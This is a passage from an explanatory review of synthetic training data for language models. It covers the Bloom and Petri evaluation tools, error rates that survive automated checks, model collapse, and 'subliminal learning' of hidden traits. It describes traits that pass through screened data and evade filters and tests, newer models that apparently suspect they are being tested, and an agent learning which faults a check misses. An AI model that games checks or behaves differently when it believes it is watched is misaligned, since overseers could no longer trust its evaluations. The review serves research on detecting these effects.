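4. **Judgment:** A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behavior, and a second judge summarizes the whole set.

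The main result is the elicitation rate, which is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only 40 conversations, the true figure for Opus 4.1 could be from about 0.75 to 0.93. The researchers had also refined the judge's prompts by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably improved the models' results. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on very low and very high scores, which is helpful for a measure based on a cutoff.

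The researchers then tested whether Bloom could recognize planted behaviors. They gave a model hidden instructions to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery or a growing emotional attachment to the user, and ran 50 conversations with and without the instructions. The judge never saw the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, where the transcripts showed the normal model promoting itself about as often as the altered one.

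This is good evidence that Bloom detects strong, consistent behaviors. But a model that follows an explicit instruction may show a quirk far more openly than one that picked up a weak tendency in training. The experiment also doesn't show that an elicitation rate of 15% matches how often the behavior occurs in real use, since the agent playing the user is trying to bring it out.

The rate also depends on which model plays the user. One quirk made the model increasingly cheerful over a conversation. With Opus 4.1 running the conversations, the altered and normal models differed by about 6 points on the 10-point scale, but with GPT-5 they differed by only 1. Another test measured how much four Claude models favored themselves when judging. The ranking changed considerably with the reasoning effort of Bloom's own agents, although Sonnet 4.5 was nearly always the least biased. Gupta and colleagues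 therefore advise users to report the full configuration with every result.

Bloom relies on people to revise its tests. Researchers generate a few samples, check whether they capture the intended behavior, and edit the settings and prompts before the full run. Its agent adapts within a conversation, but no stage uses the finished scores to write better scenarios.

Anthropic has since integrated Bloom with Petri, a tool that searches more broadly for unexpected bad behavior, and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluations (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, May 2026).

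Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is a new version of Bloom that uses Petri's software to run the conversations. It writes a detailed scoring rubric for each behavior. It also scores each conversation for realism and for signs that the model suspects it is being tested, a problem that Gupta and colleagues had found in newer Claude models. A judge can detect this suspicion only if the model reveals it in the conversation.

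Users still make the revisions in this version. Its documentation recommends correcting the agent's account of the behavior before generating scenarios, then deleting unrealistic scenarios and adjusting the rubric before testing any model.

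## How errors and hidden traits pass from generated data into models

None of the checks in these systems catches every faulty example, so some errors reach the student model. How many depends on the check and on how many faulty examples the agent wrote. Repeated training on generated data can also erase rare cases, and a student can inherit traits from the model that wrote its data even when every example is correct.

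### How many errors survive a check

Suppose that a share e of an agent's candidates is wrong, and that the check accepts right candidates with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The share of errors among the accepted examples is:

error share = eb / (eb + (1 − e)a)

Suppose a check accepts 90% of right candidates and 20% of wrong ones. If 30 of 100 candidates are wrong, it accepts 63 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so about 9% of the accepted candidates are wrong. If 80 of 100 are wrong, it accepts 18 right ones and 16 wrong ones, and the figure rises to about 47%. A generator makes more mistakes on hard material, as R-Zero's labels showed, so pushing for harder questions can sharply raise the share of wrong items in a dataset.

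An agent that revises its work until the check accepts it may also raise b, by learning which faults the check misses. If b rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the two error shares become 22% and 73%. These values are illustrative, and a real check is probably less reliable on hard questions than on easy ones.

For *MeditronFO* (2026), a pipeline for training medical language models, a clinician read 60 generated items from an earlier version of the data and found factual errors in six. Two judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4, screened the same items, and each flagged three of the six. The reported agreement statistics imply that Gemini flagged about 12 items, including about nine that the clinician considered factually sound. Discarding everything Gemini flagged would leave about 48 items, three of them with errors, which lowers the error share only from 10% to about 6%. From these counts, a is 0.83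 and b is 0.5 in the formula, much worse than in the illustration. But with only six errors in the sample, the true value of b could be from about 0.12 to 0.88.

Running code is usually a stronger check, but it needs correct tests. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated competitive programming tasks and had several models solve each one. They used the most common output for each test input as the expected output, chose the solution that did best on these tests, and confirmed the choice on tests they had set aside. They also dropped the 36.9% of tasks that GPT-5 couldn't solve at all. People who audited 150 tasks from the training data found that 90.0% were well defined and 87.3% had a correct solution.

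About one solution in eight was therefore wrong despite the cross-checking. The vote had been right 94.7% of the time on existing problems with known answers, so testing a check on established problems may overstate how well it works on generated ones. Even with these errors, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the data scored 67.5% on LiveCodeBench, an existing test of competitive programming, more than 40 points above its starting version.

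### Model collapse

An error that does little harm in one round of training can grow if the trained model generates the next model's training data, and researchers warned in 2023 and 2024 that this could ruin later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which generated data pollutes the training set of the next generation of models. Models first lose information about rare cases, and later their output looks little like the original data.

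The main experiment started with a small language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. That model wrote a dataset of the same size, the next model was trained on it, and the process was repeated. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, was 34 after training on the original text. It rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained on none of that text, but the increase was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of it.

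A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, shows how variety disappears. Draw n samples from a curve with mean μ and variance σ², fit a new curve to them, draw n samples from the new curve, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean, m. For any set of samples:

average of (x − μ)² = fitted variance + (m − μ)²

The left side averages σ². The last term averages σ²/n, which is the variance of a mean of n samples. The expected fitted variance is therefore σ² − σ²/n, and after k generations it is:

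expected variance = σ² × (1 − 1/n)^k

With 100 samples per generation, 0.99^100 is about 0.37, so about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 generations.

Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n when they estimate a variance, which removes this shrinkage on average. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still falls to zero in the long run, because random errors multiply. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the starting value. With 100 samples per generation, the variance in a typical run falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations. The average over all runs stays constant only because a minority of runs end with a larger variance than they started with.

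Rare cases can disappear much sooner. A case that makes up one in 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If it is absent, a model that only copies the frequencies in its data can never produce it again. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that a word with c occurrences in the original data survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−c/k). For a word with ten occurrences, this lower bound is about 63% after ten generations and 10% after 100. The paper also shows that the number of generations a Gaussian takes to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so large datasets collapse slowly. Agents often produce only a few thousand examples, where a rare skill may appear just a few times.

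### Keeping the original data or selecting with a verifier

These results are for the case where each new dataset replaces the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested keeping the old data and adding to it. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. The error on test stories rose over the generations when new data replaced old data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. The error also rose, though more slowly, when they replaced the old data with ever larger synthetic sets, so having more data doesn't fully explain the difference.

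They also proved a version of the result for linear regression. If each generation's data replaces the earlier data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations produce ten times the error of one. If the data accumulates, generation i adds at most 1/i² as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. But in an experiment with an image generator, accumulating data slowed the decline without stopping it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

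*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, that collapse persists in a mixture unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* holds the total amount of data fixed and compares a mixture with purely real data, so it tests whether a synthetic example is as good as the real one it replaces. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error keeps growing, and a model's error can stop growing while still being higher than that of a model trained on real data.

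*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. In one graph, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. One group of researchers called this collapse, while another cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data, but they consider the loss of rare cases a real threat.

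Later theory has mostly narrowed the conditions for collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data protects well-behaved models, but that some models still collapse severely. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output. In these networks, a model can learn from synthetic data alone without collapsing, as long as the model that generated the data has stable sources.

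Another approach is to use a verifier to select which synthetic data to keep. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that, in linear regression, this can improve or degrade a model, depending on the amount of data and the verifier's strictness and bias. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset was much better than unverified data and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. But a verifier with a consistent bias makes the same mistakes in every generation, so repeated selection can reinforce them.

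Autodata, Agentic Data Engineering and CurateEvo are less exposed to this kind of collapse than the early experiments suggest, because each trains a fresh student on data that other models helped to write. This avoids a long chain of students, each trained on the previous one's output. R-Zero and MASS are closer to the early experiments because they feed a model's output back to it. All five systems can still lose variety within a single round if they repeatedly select the same kind of example.

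### Subliminal learning

A dataset can be accurate and varied and still change a student in ways that nobody intended. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the design:

1. The teacher receives an instruction such as "You love owls."
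2. It continues short lists of numbers. After 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, for example, it might write 654, 823 and 571.
3. A program discards any answer that contains something other than numbers in the requested format.
4. A student that starts from the same base model learns to reproduce the remaining answers. It never sees the instruction about owls.

After training, the student often names the owl as its favorite animal and mentions owls in answers to everyday questions. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher that favored cats and 25,800 number lists, one student named the cat in 87% of its answers. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

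Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a short geometric explanation for a teacher whose own weights have changed. Let d be the step from the shared starting weights to the teacher's weights, and u the step that the student takes in training. Then:

change in squared distance to the teacher = |u|² − 2(u · d)

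The product u · d is positive if the student's step, u, points even partly toward the teacher, where d is the vector from the student's weights to the teacher's. Suppose d has length 1, u has length 0.1, and u · d is 0.03. The squared distance between the two models then changes by |u|² − 2(u · d) = 0.01 − 0.06 = −0.05. The student moves closer to the teacher and may acquire some of its preferences, even though the data contains no mention of them. In a model with different starting weights, the same step would not have the same effect on behavior.

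In many of the experiments, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such an instruction works much like adding a fixed set of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Training on the teacher's output gives the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data, nearly all the transfer disappeared. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer to one model, and steering that model directly with the vectors for these preferences had no effect either.

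### How easily traits transfer

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. With LoRA, the effect was strongest at a medium rank (the rank determines how many added weights the student learns).

Feng and colleagues dispute this. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. The student that named the cat in 87% of its answers had a rank of 1, while a student with all its weights trained did so in 3%. Transfer also grew stronger with other restraints on training, such as a penalty on large weight changes, and with more distinct examples, so the effect is not specific to LoRA. LoRA and large datasets are both common, and RSIBench-Data used LoRA for all its training.

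Transfer through numbers also does not strictly require a shared base model, though it is much weaker between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or architecture. They counted a student as affected if it was more likely to name the teacher's animal than every comparison student was. When the teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of students were affected, and among them the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. Between two different architectures, 14% were affected, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

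The difference was less clear when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Cura 1T's self-distillation stage also trains a model on a teacher's probabilities, so filtering only the text would miss some of what the student learns from.

Autodata has some protection because Kimi writes the questions for a Qwen student, which then trains on its own answers. The risk is greater when a model makes data for a copy of itself, as in MASS and Kimi K2.6's attempt at self-improvement. But most of the evidence concerns harmless preferences for animals, and none of it shows how often an unwanted trait would pass through an ordinary data pipeline.

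### Why screening the data is not enough

A content filter or human reader would find nothing objectionable in a list of numbers from a teacher model that prefers cats. Filters can also fail on ordinary text. In phantom transfer, an experiment described by Feng and colleagues, a teacher model with a preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests. A word filter removes answers that mention the target of the preference, and a judge model that is told the target removes answers with subtle signs of the preference. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, sometimes even when their base model differs from the teacher's. Later studies found faint traces of the preference in these answers that judge models and people can often recognize, so better screening might help in this case.

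Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Screening still helps remove openly harmful examples, but a clean result isn't evidence that the trained model will be safe, so developers also have to test the model itself.

Those tests can also miss an inherited trait. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on data from a teacher model that favored wolves. During training, the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, called the model ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the students mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers about favorite animals, compared with no more than 1% under Qwen's usual prompt. Feng and colleagues found that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal in one word, yet mention the teacher's favorite animal in everyday answers. A good test therefore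 varies the system prompt and includes indirect questions.

Testing for a trait is harder when nobody suspects it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that some existing methods require developers to know which trait they are looking for. It proposes a method that discovers inherited traits without that knowledge by learning from how a teacher's trait enters the data the teacher generates. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, which complicates testing.

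### Judges that favor their own answers

A judge's preferences can also shape a dataset by influencing which examples the agent keeps. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers measuring this preference have to separate it from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgments of the same answers.

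*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares each judge's ranking of its own medical answer with other judges' rankings of that answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, even Qwen, whose answers ranked first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it doesn't depend on a label. The judges may prefer text that resembles what they would write.

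The evidence that judges favor answers from their own model family is more mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found a similar preference, but its calculation includes the judge's own answers, so it can't show whether judges favor related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that assess text about images, tested 12 pairs of different Qwen-based models and found a positive preference in 9. *Play Favorites* (2025) found no family preference in Llama and Mistral models. It found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, while older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. Developers therefore can't apply one standard correction to every judge.

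### What mixed judges and human samples can repair

Using judges from several families reduces the influence of any one model's preferences. It can also catch more errors if the judges make different mistakes. In the earlier illustration, 80 of 100 candidates were wrong, and one judge left an error share of 47%. Adding an equally accurate judge with independent mistakes, and requiring both to accept an example, lowers b to 0.04 and a to 0.81, which reduces the error share to about 16%. If both judges make exactly the same mistakes, the error share stays at 47%.

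Real judges fall somewhere in between. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor not only their own answers but also those of models that behave like them, so using judges from different brands doesn't guarantee independent judgments. The two judges in *MeditronFO* each caught three of six errors, so together they would catch between three and six, depending on how many they both found. Using a mix of judges also can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong thing.

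Human review of a sample can show how much the judges miss if the reviewers know the subject, but the samples are usually too small for precise estimates. In *MeditronFO*, six errors in 60 items are consistent with a true error rate between 5% and 20%. Even with 150 tasks, the range for wrong solutions in *X-Coder* is about 8% to 19%. Measuring a 10% error rate to within two percentage points would take about 860 items.

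When people review a sample, they directly fix only the examples they read, but the review can reveal a recurring fault that the agent can then fix in its recipe. If reviewers read only accepted examples, they can estimate the error share but not a or b. They also have to read some rejected examples to find out how many good examples the check throws away and whether these are mostly the hard ones.
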